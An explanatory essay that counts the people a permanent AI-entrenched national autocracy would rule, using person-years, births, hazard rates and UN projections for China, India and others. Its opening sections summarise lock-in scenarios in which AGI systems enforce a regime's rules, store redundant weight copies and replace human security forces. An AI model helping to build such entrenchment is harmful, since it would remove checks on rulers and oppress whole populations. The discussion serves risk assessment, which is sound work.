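# Counting the people a permanent national AI autocracy would rule: population share, person-years and births

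## What an entrenched national AI autocracy is and why its subjects are counted

An autocracy is a government in which one person or a small group holds power without effective checks. An entrenched national AI autocracy is one that rules a single state, not the rest of the world, and that AI has made practically impossible to remove. Much of the writing on AI and permanent dictatorship concerns a world government, or at least a state that dominates all the others. One way to begin estimating how much of humanity's future a national regime would affect is to count the people it would rule, today and in later generations.

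The word "autocratic" covers more than totalitarian rule. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, give the common definition of authoritarianism as a political system with limited pluralism, competition or executive accountability. Totalitarianism is the extreme form, in which the state enforces everyone's complete subservience. Stephen Clare uses "totalitarianism" in that sense in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. A permanent authoritarian regime that is not totalitarian still belongs in the count, although it may do much less harm to each person it rules.

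"Practically impossible to remove" means practically impossible for anyone except the rulers, who might still reform the state or give up power. The philosopher William MacAskill points out in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that in some of the central cases of "lock-in", the people in power could change course but do not. A "national" autocracy does not govern other countries, though it may trade with them or threaten them.

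Autocracy is common. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. AI might make autocracy permanent.

### How AI could make one government permanent

The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for four years and the Nazis ruled Germany for twelve. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948, a long time for a totalitarian regime. In a profile for 80,000 Hours, Clare attributes the fall of such regimes to three forces. The first is foreign armies, which defeated Nazi Germany, fascist Italy, imperial Japan and the Khmer Rouge. The second is opponents at home, who can undermine a ruler. The third is what Clare calls the succession problem, in which regimes sometimes liberalise or collapse after an especially oppressive leader dies or steps down.

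The most detailed argument about AI deals with succession. The report "AGI and Lock-in", by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, sets it out, and Forethought summarizes it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. A ruler who wants a set of rules to last first trains an AGI to understand the rules and to have enforcing them as its goal. The ruler then gives the AGI the means to enforce them. The AGI could run the country outright, or the state could build all its police and military AI to obey the rules, to stop anyone from building AI that does not, and to defer to the AGI in a dispute. The regime stores copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, at several sites so that no single attack destroys them all. Systems that go on learning may still drift from their first goals, so the regime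 can reload the original AGI from storage and have it check whether the working systems still hold those goals. MacAskill compares this to bringing back Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution in person.

MacAskill's scenario involves a single power that dominates the world, but he adds that the same kind of lock-in could happen within an individual country. It could last indefinitely if the country later dominated the world or kept a stable share of world power. A ruler might also avoid the succession problem more directly, with drugs that stop ageing or an AI that closely imitates the ruler's personality. MacAskill's example is a Stalin who lives on as software and fills every post in the Politburo and the police with copies of himself.

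AI could help a ruler overcome internal resistance by finding opponents earlier, through surveillance and lie detection, and by reducing the number of people whose cooperation the ruler needs. Soldiers have sometimes refused orders they thought unjust, which autonomous weapons would not do. 80,000 Hours also argues that governments now have a selfish reason to look after their people, since healthy and contented workers produce more and pay more tax, and that automation could remove that reason.

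Some of the tools such a regime would use already exist. Sania and colleagues traced the development and use of six AI systems, including the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in China and Sfera in Russia. The other four operate in the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Israel. They argue that AI extends the reach of authoritarian practices rather than originating them, and sharply lowers the cost and labour of surveillance. This is good evidence that repression is getting cheaper, but much weaker evidence that any regime can make itself permanent. Clare notes that new technology could also help resistance movements share information. MacAskill's most extreme possibility, a regime that could choose the preferences of the next generation, is further off. Such a regime would hardly need surveillance, because nobody would want to rebel.

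Outside rivals are a harder problem for a national regime than for a global one. In Clare's account, a state with far better AI uses its military edge to dominate everyone else. A national regime has not done this, so it has to keep surviving alongside its rivals. Forethought suggests one way it might, through lasting "defence-dominance", a condition in which holding territory is much easier and cheaper than taking it. Castles and trenches once gave defenders such an advantage, until new weapons ended it. MacAskill thinks advanced technology could make the advantage permanent, but the setting he finds plausible for this is the settlement of other star systems, which would do little to help a state with land borders on Earth.

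Rivals might also leave the regime alone by choice. Clare expects other countries to resist, since a stable totalitarian superpower would be bad for all of them. David Althaus, who has written on long-term risks from malevolent leaders, doubts this in a reply to Clare's article. Autocracies often help one another, as Germany, Italy and Japan did in the 1940s and as Russia, China, Venezuela, Iran and North Korea seem to do now. Free countries may weigh national sovereignty and their own likely losses against the suffering of people abroad. Still, centuries of peace with its neighbours looks like the least secure of the conditions for a permanent national regime.

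The regime would not need all of these tools at the start. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government that can secure itself for 10 years uses that time to develop the means of lasting another 20, and then another 40. His example is a world government, and a national one would have to do this under foreign pressure.

The probability of such a regime is very uncertain. Clare multiplies a 25% chance that technology makes entrenchment possible within about a century, a 25% chance that someone tries it, and a 5% chance that they gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed, which gives about 0.3%, or roughly 1 in 330. This could be too low for the national case, because a regime that seeks to rule only one country may not need a decisive advantage over its rivals. Althaus puts the chance that a totalitarian or fanatical regime controls a non-trivial part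 of the future, and causes suffering on a vast scale, at perhaps more than 1%. A head count assumes that the regime exists, so calculating an expected loss requires multiplying the count by a probability of this kind.

### Existential catastrophe and the one-country case

Disasters of this size are usually compared with existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. The wording goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) kept both parts of the definition but specified potential "for desirable future development". Toby Ord's shorter definition, quoted in *A polycrisis threat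 model for AI* (Bales, 2025), is "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential".

A permanent worldwide autocracy fits these definitions fairly easily. Ord gives a permanent, dystopian dictatorship as an example, alongside an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation. Bostrom's 2013 paper mentions a stable global regime that blocks further technological change. Nobody remains outside such a regime to build something better or put pressure on its rulers.

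A permanent autocracy in a single country fits the category of existential risk much less clearly. Bostrom's 2002 paper sorts risks by the size of the group directly affected (personal, local or global) and by whether the group can recover. Its examples of local, "terminal" harms are genocide and permanent enslavement, and a permanent national tyranny would seem to belong with them, outside the existential category. The 2013 paper extends the scale of scope over time, so that it runs from one person, through a region and the world population, to all or almost all future generations. A regime that rules a fifth of humanity forever is at the far end of that scale in time but only "local" in space, and the scale has no place for that combination.

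The remaining question is how much of humanity's future such a regime would take. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, observes that it is not completely clear what an existential catastrophe is, and asks, among other things, whether to define it by lost potential or by lost expected value. Whether a partial loss can count as drastic depends on such choices, but it helps to know the size of the loss whichever definition is used.

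Clare comes closest to an answer. An earlier version of the 80,000 Hours profile described stable totalitarianism as a global regime, and the later version adds a scenario called "One country is lost", in which a government uses AI to entrench its rule over a single large population. The government would not have to invent the technology first, since it could buy, copy or steal it. Clare also writes that a totalitarian ruler of one of today's most powerful countries could control "a significant fraction of humanity's future" by becoming entrenched there, and suggests that this may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long term.

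Neither passage gives a figure for the fraction. The remark about great powers also combines three things: the people the regime would oppress, its influence on shared decisions such as how states govern space, and the chance that it later expands, which the words "in expectation" allow for. Population data can put a number only on the first.

### What a head count measures

Clare does give population shares for the past. Communist regimes ruled about 33% of the world's people in the mid-1980s, the British Empire ruled about 25% at its peak, and the Mongols ruled 30% of the world's people on 20% of its land. A population share is the number of people ruled by a state, or by a group of states in the communist case, divided by the world population at the same date.

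Autocracies' share of the world is much larger when measured by population than by economic output. Althaus guesses that autocracies produce 20–25% of world GDP and infers, as a "naive extrapolation", that a coalition of them might control 20–25% of humanity's future. Almost six billion people, roughly 70% of the world's population, live in countries without free and fair elections. Part of the gap comes from different lists of countries, but much of it arises because people in autocracies are on average poorer than people in democracies, so measuring by output gives them less weight.

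A head count measures how many people the regime rules, which matters most to anyone concerned with the oppression itself. It leaves out land, natural resources and economic output, which affect much of what the regime could do with its power. It also leaves out the effects on outsiders, who may face threats or an arms race. A small, rich state with advanced AI could affect the world far more than one would expect from its population.

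A share of today's population is also only a starting point, because the regime is supposed to last and shares change over time. China's share, for instance, is falling. Describing these changes requires a few terms from demography.

### Fertility, generations and momentum

The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates. At a rate of 2.1, a thousand women would have 2,100 children, of whom about 1,025 would be girls, since boys slightly outnumber girls at birth. If about 98% of the girls live to childbearing age, about 1,000 daughters replace the 1,000 mothers. The net reproduction rate, *R*, is the number of surviving daughters per woman, which here is 1. A total fertility rate of about 2.1 is therefore the replacement level, at which a population without migration keeps the same size in the long run. The replacement level is higher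 where more girls die young. At a fertility rate of 1.05, the thousand women would have about 500 surviving daughters, so *R* is 0.5 and each generation is half the size of the one before. If *R* stays constant, the size of a generation changes by a factor of *R*ⁿ after *n* generations, so after three generations at 0.5 it is one eighth of its original size.

The total population responds more slowly because it contains several generations. Suppose a closed country has 90 million people: 40 million under 30, 30 million aged 30 to 59, and 20 million aged 60 to 89. Apart from the early deaths that *R* already takes into account, everyone lives to 90. Every 30 years the oldest group dies, the other two move up one step, and a new youngest group takes its place, *R* times the size of the previous youngest group. The table shows the total, in millions, for three paths of *R*.

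| Year | *R* = 1 throughout | *R* = 0.5 throughout | *R* = 0.5 until year 60, then 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 30 | 110 | 90 | 90 |
| 60 | 120 | 70 | 70 |
| 90 | 120 | 35 | 40 |
| 120 | 120 | 17.5 | 30 |

This example is a small cohort-component projection, a method that ages each birth cohort and applies assumed births, deaths and migration. Full projections work year by year, but this one uses 30-year steps and leaves out migration.

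In the first path, every generation exactly replaces itself, but the population still grows by a third because the large young group ages and fills the older age groups. Demographers call this momentum. It also hides decline until the large generations die. In the second path, births halve at once, yet in year 30 the country has as many people as at the start, 20 million of them young and 70 million older.

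Momentum can also prolong a decline. In the third path, *R* returns to 1 in year 60, when the country has 70 million people but only 10 million are under 30. If those 10 million replace themselves, they can sustain a population of 30 million, so the total keeps falling for another 60 years and settles at a third of its original size.

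## Choosing what to count and whom

A population total counts the people alive at one moment, but an entrenched regime would also rule people who die before that moment and people born after it. Four units are reasonable choices for the count. In the formulas below, *t* is the number of years since the regime became entrenched, *P*(*t*) is the population in year *t*, and *B*(*t*) is the number of births in that year. The horizon, *T*, is the number of years the count covers, and each sum (Σ) runs from year 0 to year *T* − 1.

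| Unit | Formula |
|---|---|
| People alive at a date | *P*(*t*) |
| Person-years | Σ *P*(*t*) |
| Births | Σ *B*(*t*) |
| Lives touched | *P*(0) + Σ *B*(*t*) |

A person-year is one person living for one year, so someone who spends 30 years under the regime adds 30. The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), a standard source for national projections, gives each country's population on 1 July of each year, calculated as the mean of the 1 January figures before and after. Adding up the 1 July figures closely approximates the total person-years. "Lives touched" means the number of different people who live under the regime at any time. Its formula assumes closed borders; if people can immigrate, each new immigrant adds one.

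Which unit to use depends on the question. Someone comparing the regime with the British Empire or the communist states of the 1980s needs the number of people alive at a given date, because that is what the historical figures count. Person-years suit questions about how much human life the regime would control, and they are the natural way to measure harm if it builds up with each year a person lives under the regime. Births show how many people would begin life as the regime's subjects, but leave open whether those births are good or bad. Lives touched counts each person once, whether the regime ruled them for a month or for 80 years, and is closest to how people usually report the victims of a war or an epidemic.

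A hypothetical state of 100 million people shows how far counts in different units can diverge. On the steady path, everyone lives to exactly 80, and the state has 1.25 million births and 1.25 million deaths a year. On the path with longer lives, births stay at 1.25 million a year, but everyone lives to 100 from year 0. On the shrinking path, people live to 80, the population halves every 50 years, and its age mix has already adjusted to the decline.

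| Over 100 years | Steady | Longer lives | Shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at the start | 100 million | 100 million | 100 million |
| People in year 100 | 100 million | 125 million | 25 million |
| Person-years | 10 billion | 12.2 billion | 5.4 billion |
| Births | 125 million | 125 million | 37 million |
| Lives touched | 225 million | 225 million | 137 million |

In year 100 the shrinking state has a quarter as many people as the steady one. Over the whole century, it has 30% as many births, 54% as many person-years and 61% as many lives touched. Most of the gap between the percentages for births and lives touched comes from the people alive at the start, who count as lives touched but not as births.

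The steady state is a stationary population, in which births equal deaths and the mix of ages never changes. Its size equals yearly births times life expectancy, an identity set out in *On Equality and Inequality in Stationary Populations* (2017). Here that is 1.25 million times 80, or 100 million. If life expectancy rises to 100, nobody dies for the first 20 years, so the population grows by 1.25 million a year and then settles at 125 million. A regime whose medical technology extended lives would therefore rule more person-years, but the total number of people it ever ruled would stay the same because there would be no additional births.

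The identity holds within one uniform population but not across countries with different life expectancies. Suppose two countries each have a million births a year, with life expectancies of 80 and 60. Their populations are 80 million and 60 million, or 140 million in total. Their average life expectancy, weighted by population, is about 71.4, and multiplying it by two million births gives almost 143 million, which exceeds the true total. *Constant global population with demographic heterogeneity* proves that this always happens unless all countries have the same life expectancy. Dividing the world's population by this average therefore gives slightly too few births and overstates the regime's share of them.

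Another shortcut is to turn person-years into lives by dividing by the length of a life. Bostrom does this for humanity as a whole, converting the 10¹⁸ person-years of a billion people living on Earth for a billion years into 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. The shortcut is harmless over such a long period, but over one century it undercounts substantially because many people live only partly within the period. In the steady state, dividing ten billion person-years by 80 gives 125 million lives, 100 million fewer than the number of people alive at some point in the century.

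### Start date and horizon

The count should start when the regime becomes entrenched, which may be decades after the autocracy began. The date matters most where the population is changing quickly. If the shrinking state's regime became entrenched 25 years later, it would start with 71 million people instead of 100 million, and every person-year total for a given horizon would be 29% lower. In a growing country, a delay would raise the totals. Today's population is a good starting figure only if the regime will become entrenched soon.

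The start date may also be hard to identify, even afterwards. If a government secures itself in stages, as in MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity", it may not have become permanent in any single year. Counting from two or three possible start dates is therefore more honest than choosing one.

The UN projections run to the end of 2100, so they would cover about the first 65 years of a regime entrenched in 2035. The UN Population Division warns that projections this far ahead are highly uncertain, especially for single countries. Any count that extends past 2100 depends on assumptions about fertility that nobody can check for generations.

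The importance of the time horizon depends on how the population changes. A state with a constant population of 100 million adds 10 billion person-years every century, so its total grows without limit. The shrinking state's total approaches a ceiling of about 7.3 billion person-years, with three quarters of them in the first century and 94% in the first two, so extending the count beyond 200 years adds little.

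### Replacing "permanent" with a yearly chance of ending

No regime is certain to last forever, and a count that assumes it will can grow without limit. A more cautious method gives the regime a fixed chance, *h*, of ending in any year. It certainly exists in year 0, reaches year 1 with probability 1 − *h*, reaches year 2 with probability (1 − *h*)², and so on. Weighting each year's population by the chance that the regime still rules it gives

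expected person-years = Σ *P*(*t*)(1 − *h*)ᵗ.

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) uses a sum of the same form for the survival of humanity, with a risk per century instead of per year. An estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives, based on 10 billion lives a century for 10,000 centuries, falls to about 4 × 10¹⁰ once he includes a 20% risk of extinction in each century.

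If the regime has a 1% chance of ending each year, it lasts about 100 years on average and has a 37% chance of lasting a century. If the yearly chance is 0.1%, it lasts about 1,000 years on average and has a 90% chance of lasting a century. The table shows the expected person-years, in billions, for the state with a steady population and for the one whose population halves every 50 years.

| Yearly chance of ending | Steady, 100 years | Steady, 1,000 years | Steady, no horizon | Halving, 100 years | Halving, no horizon |
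|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | unlimited | 5.4 | 7.3 |
| 0.1% | 9.5 | 63 | 100 | 5.2 | 6.8 |
| 1% | 6.3 | 10 | 10 | 3.8 | 4.2 |

With a steady population and no horizon, the sum is *P*/*h*, so making the regime ten times as durable makes the count ten times as large. With a halving population, the same change raises the count only from 4.2 to 6.8 billion, because few people are left to rule by the time the extra durability matters. The present population and the rate of decline therefore matter more for a shrinking country than whether the regime is permanent, while the count for a country with a steady population depends almost entirely on *h*.

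Neither value of *h* is an estimate. Past regimes are a poor guide, because the scenario assumes that AI has removed the forces that brought them down. But a value of *h* can easily be too high for what people mean by "permanent". For a regime to have an even chance of lasting 10,000 years, its yearly chance of ending must be about 1 in 14,000. Thorstad similarly argues that humanity can have even a tiny chance of surviving for an immense period only if the risk in each century is extremely low.

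A constant *h* is also a simplification. A regime might be at most risk early on, before its security systems are complete. If the steady state's regime faces a 1% yearly chance of ending for 50 years and none afterwards, it has a 61% chance of surviving those 50 years. The expected total over 1,000 years is about 61 billion person-years, six times the figure for a regime that faces the 1% risk throughout. Most of that total depends on whether the regime survives the first few decades, which averaging the risk over the whole millennium would hide.

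Uncertainty about *h* has a similar effect. Suppose an analyst thinks 1% and 0.1% are equally likely. For the steady state with no horizon, these rates give expected totals of 10 billion and 100 billion person-years, which average 55 billion. Averaging the rates first gives 0.55% and a total of 18 billion. The larger figure is correct, since the long-lived regime contributes most of the expected person-years. An analyst should therefore calculate the total for each value of *h* and then average the totals.

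### From counts to shares

The regime's population share in year *t* is *P*(*t*)/*W*(*t*), where *P*(*t*) is the population it rules and *W*(*t*) is the world population. Its cumulative share is Σ*P*(*t*)/Σ*W*(*t*), its person-years divided by all humanity's over the same period. The cumulative share generally differs from the average of the yearly shares because years with a larger world population carry more weight.

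Suppose a state has 100 million people for 50 years and 50 million for the next 50, while the world has 1 billion and then 2 billion. The state's share is 10% in the first half and 2.5% in the second, an average of 6.25%. Its cumulative share is 5%, since it has 7.5 billion of the world's 150 billion person-years. The simple average overstates the cumulative share because the state's share was larger when the world's population was smaller. If the world's population shrank while the state's share was falling, the average would be too low.

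When the count includes a chance that the regime ends, the factor (1 − *h*)ᵗ applies to the regime's person-years but not to the world's, because people go on living after the regime falls. If the world's population stays at 8 billion, our state with a constant population always has 1.25% of humanity. But if its regime has a 1% chance of ending each year, the regime's expected person-years over 1,000 years are only 0.125% of the world's. A chance of human extinction, by contrast, reduces both sums, so it changes the cumulative share only by giving earlier years more weight.

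Many mistakes come from a mismatched numerator and denominator. A common one is dividing a future population by today's world population. If the halving state has 50 million people in year 50 and the world has grown from 8 to 10 billion, its share is 0.5%, not 0.625%. Dividing births by population causes larger errors. The steady state has 1.25 billion births in 1,000 years, which is 16% of the 8 billion people alive today, although it never contains more than 1.25% of humanity. Over a long enough horizon, this method gives a share above 100%. The state's births should be divided by world births over the same period, and its person-years by world person-years.

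People can also get the risk's time unit wrong. Entering a 1% risk per century as a yearly rate makes the regime in the steady state, with no time horizon, look about a hundred times less durable than it should.

### Who counts as ruled

The best basic rule is to count everyone who lives where the government can enforce its orders. Police, courts and surveillance systems act on the people within reach, whatever passport they hold. The rule also fits the available data. *Population Estimates and Projections for the World Bank* (Suzuki, Serajuddin and Mahler, 2024) explains that the bank uses a national statistical office's figures only if they are reasonably consistent with a count of the people present, which should exclude nationals living abroad.

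The number of residents in a country can differ widely from the number of citizens, mainly because of foreign workers. *The Population of the World (2024)* (Pison and Poniakina, 2024) notes that the small Persian Gulf states host many immigrant workers who live there without their families. In the United Arab Emirates, only 16% of residents are under 15 and 2% are 65 or over. Macao, a Chinese territory with its own administration, had 688,300 people at the end of 2024, but 568,700 excluding non-resident workers and students from elsewhere (Xinhua, *Census*, 2025). Counting only the local population would leave out 17% of the people living there.

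A foreign worker who can go home is less trapped than a citizen who cannot, and person-years partly reflect this, because a worker who stays five years adds only five person-years. Lives touched is a bad unit for such workers because it counts a short stay the same as a whole life. If a state has a million jobs for foreigners and each worker stays five years, a century produces 100 million person-years but 20 million lives touched.

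Nationals abroad are hard to classify because the state may still have power over them. A government can threaten their relatives at home, refuse to renew their passports, monitor what they post online or press a friendly country to send them back. AI could make this monitoring much cheaper. But most of these people can work, speak and raise children under another country's laws, so counting them as fully ruled would overstate the regime's reach.

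We can leave nationals living abroad out of the main figure and report them separately, or count each as a fraction of a resident. If our state of 100 million has 5 million nationals abroad, counting each as a full resident adds 5% to the total, while counting each as a fifth of a resident adds 1%. The fraction is a judgement, and it should be higher for an exiled dissident with family at home than for someone who left as a child. We also have to decide whether to count descendants born abroad.

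For disputed or annexed territory, the test of enforcement is again the most useful, whatever the legal claims. Statistical tables often follow a different rule. Suzuki and colleagues list several countries whose World Bank population and economic figures cover different areas. The bank's population series counts Crimea as part of Ukraine, while its economic data from 2014 count it as part of Russia. The bank adjusts the population to match before calculating income per person. A count of people under Russian rule needs a similar correction, moving Crimea's population from Ukraine's total to Russia's so that nobody is counted twice.

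China's official population total, for example, leaves out residents of Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, as well as foreigners living on the mainland, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Communiqué of the 1% National Population Sample Survey in 2025* (2026). Hong Kong and Macao have their own administrations but are under Beijing's authority, so their residents belong in a count of the people Beijing rules. Taiwan governs itself, although Beijing claims it, so its residents belong in the count only in a scenario where China takes control of the island, and only from that date.

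Figures for all four are available for the end of 2025. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* puts the mainland at 1,404.89 million. The Hong Kong Census and Statistics Department's *Mid-year population for 2026* (2026) gives a revised figure of 7.51 million for Hong Kong, and the Macao Statistics and Census Service's *Demographic statistics for the whole year and the fourth quarter of 2025* gives 0.69 million for Macao. Taiwan had 23.30 million people, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan becomes a super-aged society* (2026).

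| Boundary, end of 2025 | People (millions) | Increase over the mainland |
|---|---|---|
| Mainland | 1,404.9 | – |
| Mainland, Hong Kong and Macao | 1,413.1 | 0.6% |
| Mainland, Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan | 1,436.4 | 2.2% |

Including Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan changes China's share of the world's population only slightly. By the UN's mid-2024 figures, as listed by Pison and Poniakina, the mainland has 17.4% of the world's 8,162 million people. The share is 17.5% with Hong Kong and Macao, and 17.8% with Taiwan as well. In the UN Population Division's projections, the three territories would still add only about 2% to the mainland's population in 2100.

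The choice of data source matters about as much. The UN's figure for the mainland in mid-2024 is 1,419.3 million, about 11 million above the official Chinese total for the end of that year. That gap is larger than the populations of Hong Kong and Macao combined. Hong Kong's own total also depends on who counts as a resident, since it includes about 267,000 "mobile residents", permanent residents who spend only one to three months of a half-year in the city. Taiwan matters far more for the politics of the scenario than for the size of the count.

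## Population shares today and in the UN projections to 2100

China and India each have a little over a sixth of the world's people, about four times as many as the next largest state. The table gives the UN Population Division's totals for 1 January 2024, when its current projections begin. "China" means the mainland only. The table includes Africa as a whole only for scale, since the continent has more than fifty governments.

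| | People, 2024 (millions) | World share, 2024 | World share, 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1,420.9 | 17.5% | 21.2% |
| India | 1,444.4 | 17.8% | 16.6% |
| United States | 344.5 | 4.2% | 4.7% |
| Russia | 145.2 | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Africa | 1,497.9 | 18.4% | 12.7% |
| World | 8,127.0 | 100% | 100% |

Between 1995 and 2024 China's population grew by 17%, or 206 million people, while the world's grew by 42%, so China's share of the world's population fell by almost four percentage points. A regime's share of humanity can therefore shrink while the number of people it rules rises. In China both have been falling since the population peaked in 2021.

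China now has about 17% of the world's population. Statistics Times' *Population of China* (2026), which reproduces the UN's yearly series, lists 1.4129 billion people for July 2026, and *Population Projections by Country to 2100* puts the world total for that year at 8.30 billion. China's National Bureau of Statistics reports a slightly lower population of 1.405 billion at the end of 2025, and 7.92 million births that year.

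The UN estimates 132.5 million births worldwide in 2026, according to Qazinform's news report *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*. China accounts for only about 6% of those births, though it has about 17% of the world's people. Its share of people will gradually fall towards its share of births, though population momentum will delay the change.

### The UN medium scenario

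*World Population Prospects 2024* is still the UN's latest edition. The UN usually updates it every two years, and the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected a new edition in July 2026 (*Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand as global population could peak*, 2026). But in October 2026, the UN Population Division's website still presented the 2024 edition as its flagship report.

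The medium scenario is the UN's central path, based on many simulations of each country's future births, deaths and migration. Pew Research Center describes it as the median of many thousands of simulations, but in the 2024 edition the UN Population Division switched to the mean for fertility and life expectancy. The two differ where the simulated outcomes are lopsided, as when a few very high ones pull the mean up. In *WPP2024 Methodology Advance Unedited*, the United Nations encourages users to look at more than this one scenario.

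The next table shows the medium scenario on 1 January of 2054 and 2100.

| | 2054 (millions) | 2100 (millions) | World share, 2054 | World share, 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1,221.0 | 638.7 | 12.5% | 6.3% |
| India | 1,690.9 | 1,509.1 | 17.3% | 14.8% |
| United States | 383.8 | 421.0 | 3.9% | 4.1% |
| Russia | 135.2 | 126.4 | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| Africa | 2,593.5 | 3,807.0 | 26.5% | 37.4% |
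| World | 9,796.4 | 10,186.6 | 100% | 100% |

China is projected to lose 204 million people between mid-2024 and 2054, and 786 million by 2100, the largest fall of any country. Its population in 2100 would be about the same as in the late 1950s. The Pew Charitable Trusts put that population at 633 million, compared with 639 million in the table. Their figure is lower because it is for mid-2100, later than the table's, and China is still losing about ten million people a year by then.

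India's population peaks at 1.70 billion in the early 2060s and falls to about 1.5 billion by the end of the century. It remains the most populous country throughout. The United States grows slowly, mainly through immigration. Africa's population rises by 73% by 2054 and reaches two and a half times its present size by 2100. The world's population peaks at 10.29 billion in 2084 and then declines slowly.

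China's share falls to 6.3% by 2100, more because its own population shrinks than because the rest of the world grows. If China kept its 1,421 million people while every other country followed the UN projections, it would have 13.0% of the world's population in 2100. If China followed the projections while the rest of the world stayed at its 2024 size, it would have 8.7%.

### Person-years from 2024 to 2100

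The UN's totals for 2024, 2054 and 2100, plus the peak where a population peaks in between, give a close estimate of the sum of the yearly populations. The estimate assumes that the population changes in a straight line from each date to the next, so the person-years in each period equal its length in years multiplied by the average of its first and last populations.

For China, the 30 years to 2054 give

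30 × (1,420.9 + 1,221.0) / 2 = 39,600 million,

and the 46 years from 2054 to 2100 give

46 × (1,221.0 + 638.7) / 2 = 42,800 million.

China's total is about 82 billion person-years. The same method gives 734 billion for the world, so China's cumulative share is 11.2%. The table also shows the count for a regime that becomes entrenched at the start of 2035.

| | Person-years from 2024 (billions) | Cumulative share from 2024 | Person-years from 2035 (billions) | Cumulative share from 2035 |
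|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 82.4 | 11.2% | 67.2 | 10.5% |
| India | 121.6 | 16.6% | 105.2 | 16.4% |
| United States | 29.4 | 4.0% | 25.6 | 4.0% |
| Russia | 10.2 | 1.4% | 8.6 | 1.3% |
| Africa | 208.6 | 28.4% | 189.9 | 29.6% |
| World | 733.9 | 100% | 641.2 | 100% |

The straight lines introduce a small error. China is now losing only about 3 million people a year, less than half the average rate up to 2054, so its population in the UN scenario is above the straight line at first. Using a curve instead adds about half a billion person-years to China's total. The world's growth also slows, and a similar correction adds roughly 5 billion person-years to the world total, so China's share stays at 11.2%.

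Today's populations are a poor guide to how many person-years each regime would rule by 2100. India has only 2% more people than China now, but an Indian regime would rule almost one and a half times as many person-years. China has four times as many people as the United States now, but a Chinese regime would rule 2.8 times as many person-years as an American one.

Some smaller countries also account for more person-years than their present populations suggest. By the same method, Pakistan has about 30 billion and Nigeria about 29 billion, close to the American total. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has about 20 billion, twice as many as Russia, although Russia has more people today.

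China's person-years are also weighted towards the near future, with 48% of them in the first 30 of the 76 years. China's share of the world's person-years is 14.7% in those 30 years and 9.2% from 2054 to 2100. Counted to 2100, a regime entrenched in 2035 therefore has a smaller share than one entrenched in 2024.

### The assumed recovery in fertility

Births are the least certain part of a long projection. The UN Population Division expects fertility to keep falling where families are large and to recover a little where it is already very low. It projects that the total fertility rate will rise to 1.4 births per woman by 2100 in the 63 countries and areas whose populations have already peaked, including China, with a 95% chance that the figure will be between 1.2 and 1.8. The rate now averages 1.0 in those of the 63 that are in eastern and south-eastern Asia.

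The evidence for a recovery comes from 39 countries where fertility fell below two children per woman and then rose over at least two successive five-year periods. The UN also expects greater gender equality and better opportunities for young families to help people have the children they want. The total fertility rate can also rise when women stop postponing having children, because postponement pushes the rate below the number of children they will eventually have.

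All 39 countries the UN chose had a recovery, so they can show what one looks like but are little evidence of how likely one is. The fertility rate is below 0.75 births per woman in South Korea and Hong Kong. *Terra Incognita*, a study reported by Qazinform and written by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, examined 236 countries and territories from 1950 to 2023. It found a long-term decline in fertility in 219 of them, with no clear sign that the decline is levelling off.

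The UN's constant-fertility scenario shows what happens without a recovery in fertility by keeping each country's rate at its 2023 level. In 2100, the countries whose populations have already peaked would together average about 1.15 births per woman, 18% fewer than the 1.4 in the medium scenario.

By a rough calculation, this would reduce China's person-years before 2100 by about 1.5 billion, less than 2% of the total. This is the loss if China would otherwise have 8.8 million births a year, about the number the UN expected for 2025, and the shortfall in births grows steadily from nothing in 2024 to 18% in 2100. About 60 million fewer people would be born by 2100, but many of them would have been born late in the century and added few person-years before 2100.

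China's own recovery may be steeper than the group's, because its fertility starts lower. Even if the shortfall reached a third by 2100, the loss would be only about 2.8 billion person-years, or 3%, though the population in 2100 would be about 17% smaller. The calculation leaves out the children the missing people would have had, which makes the estimate too low, and the fall in births the UN already expects, which makes it too high.

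China's total changes so little because most of it will be lived by people who are already alive. Even if China had 8.8 million births every year and nobody born after 2024 died before 2100, people born after 2024 would live only about 25 billion of the 82 billion person-years. At least 69% of the total therefore comes from the present population. A return to high fertility would not change the total quickly either, and the UN puts the chance of China returning to 2.1 children per woman within 30 years at 0.1% or less.

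### What China's recent births change

China's births are already below the UN's medium scenario. Wood Mackenzie puts the 2025 birth rate at 5.6 per 1,000 people, the lowest ever recorded. The rate is 6.2 in the UN's medium scenario and 4.7 in its low-fertility scenario, so the reported rate is two fifths of the way from the medium scenario to the low one. The medium scenario implies about 8.8 million births, roughly 0.9 million more than China recorded.

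The consultancy also points out that China's population is 9.6 million below the UN projection. The official count was already about 9.4 million below the UN's estimate at the end of 2024, and one year of low births has hardly widened that gap. The 9.6 million figure is therefore little further evidence of a faster decline.

The UN expected China's population to fall by about 3.2 million during 2025, and the official loss was 3.4 million. Births were 0.9 million lower than the UN expected, which alone would have raised the loss to about 4.1 million, so the UN must have assumed more deaths or more emigration than the official statistics record. Such differences can hide a shortfall in births over a few years. They matter less over a century, because a missing birth removes a whole lifetime from the count, far more than the few years added when an elderly person lives a little longer.

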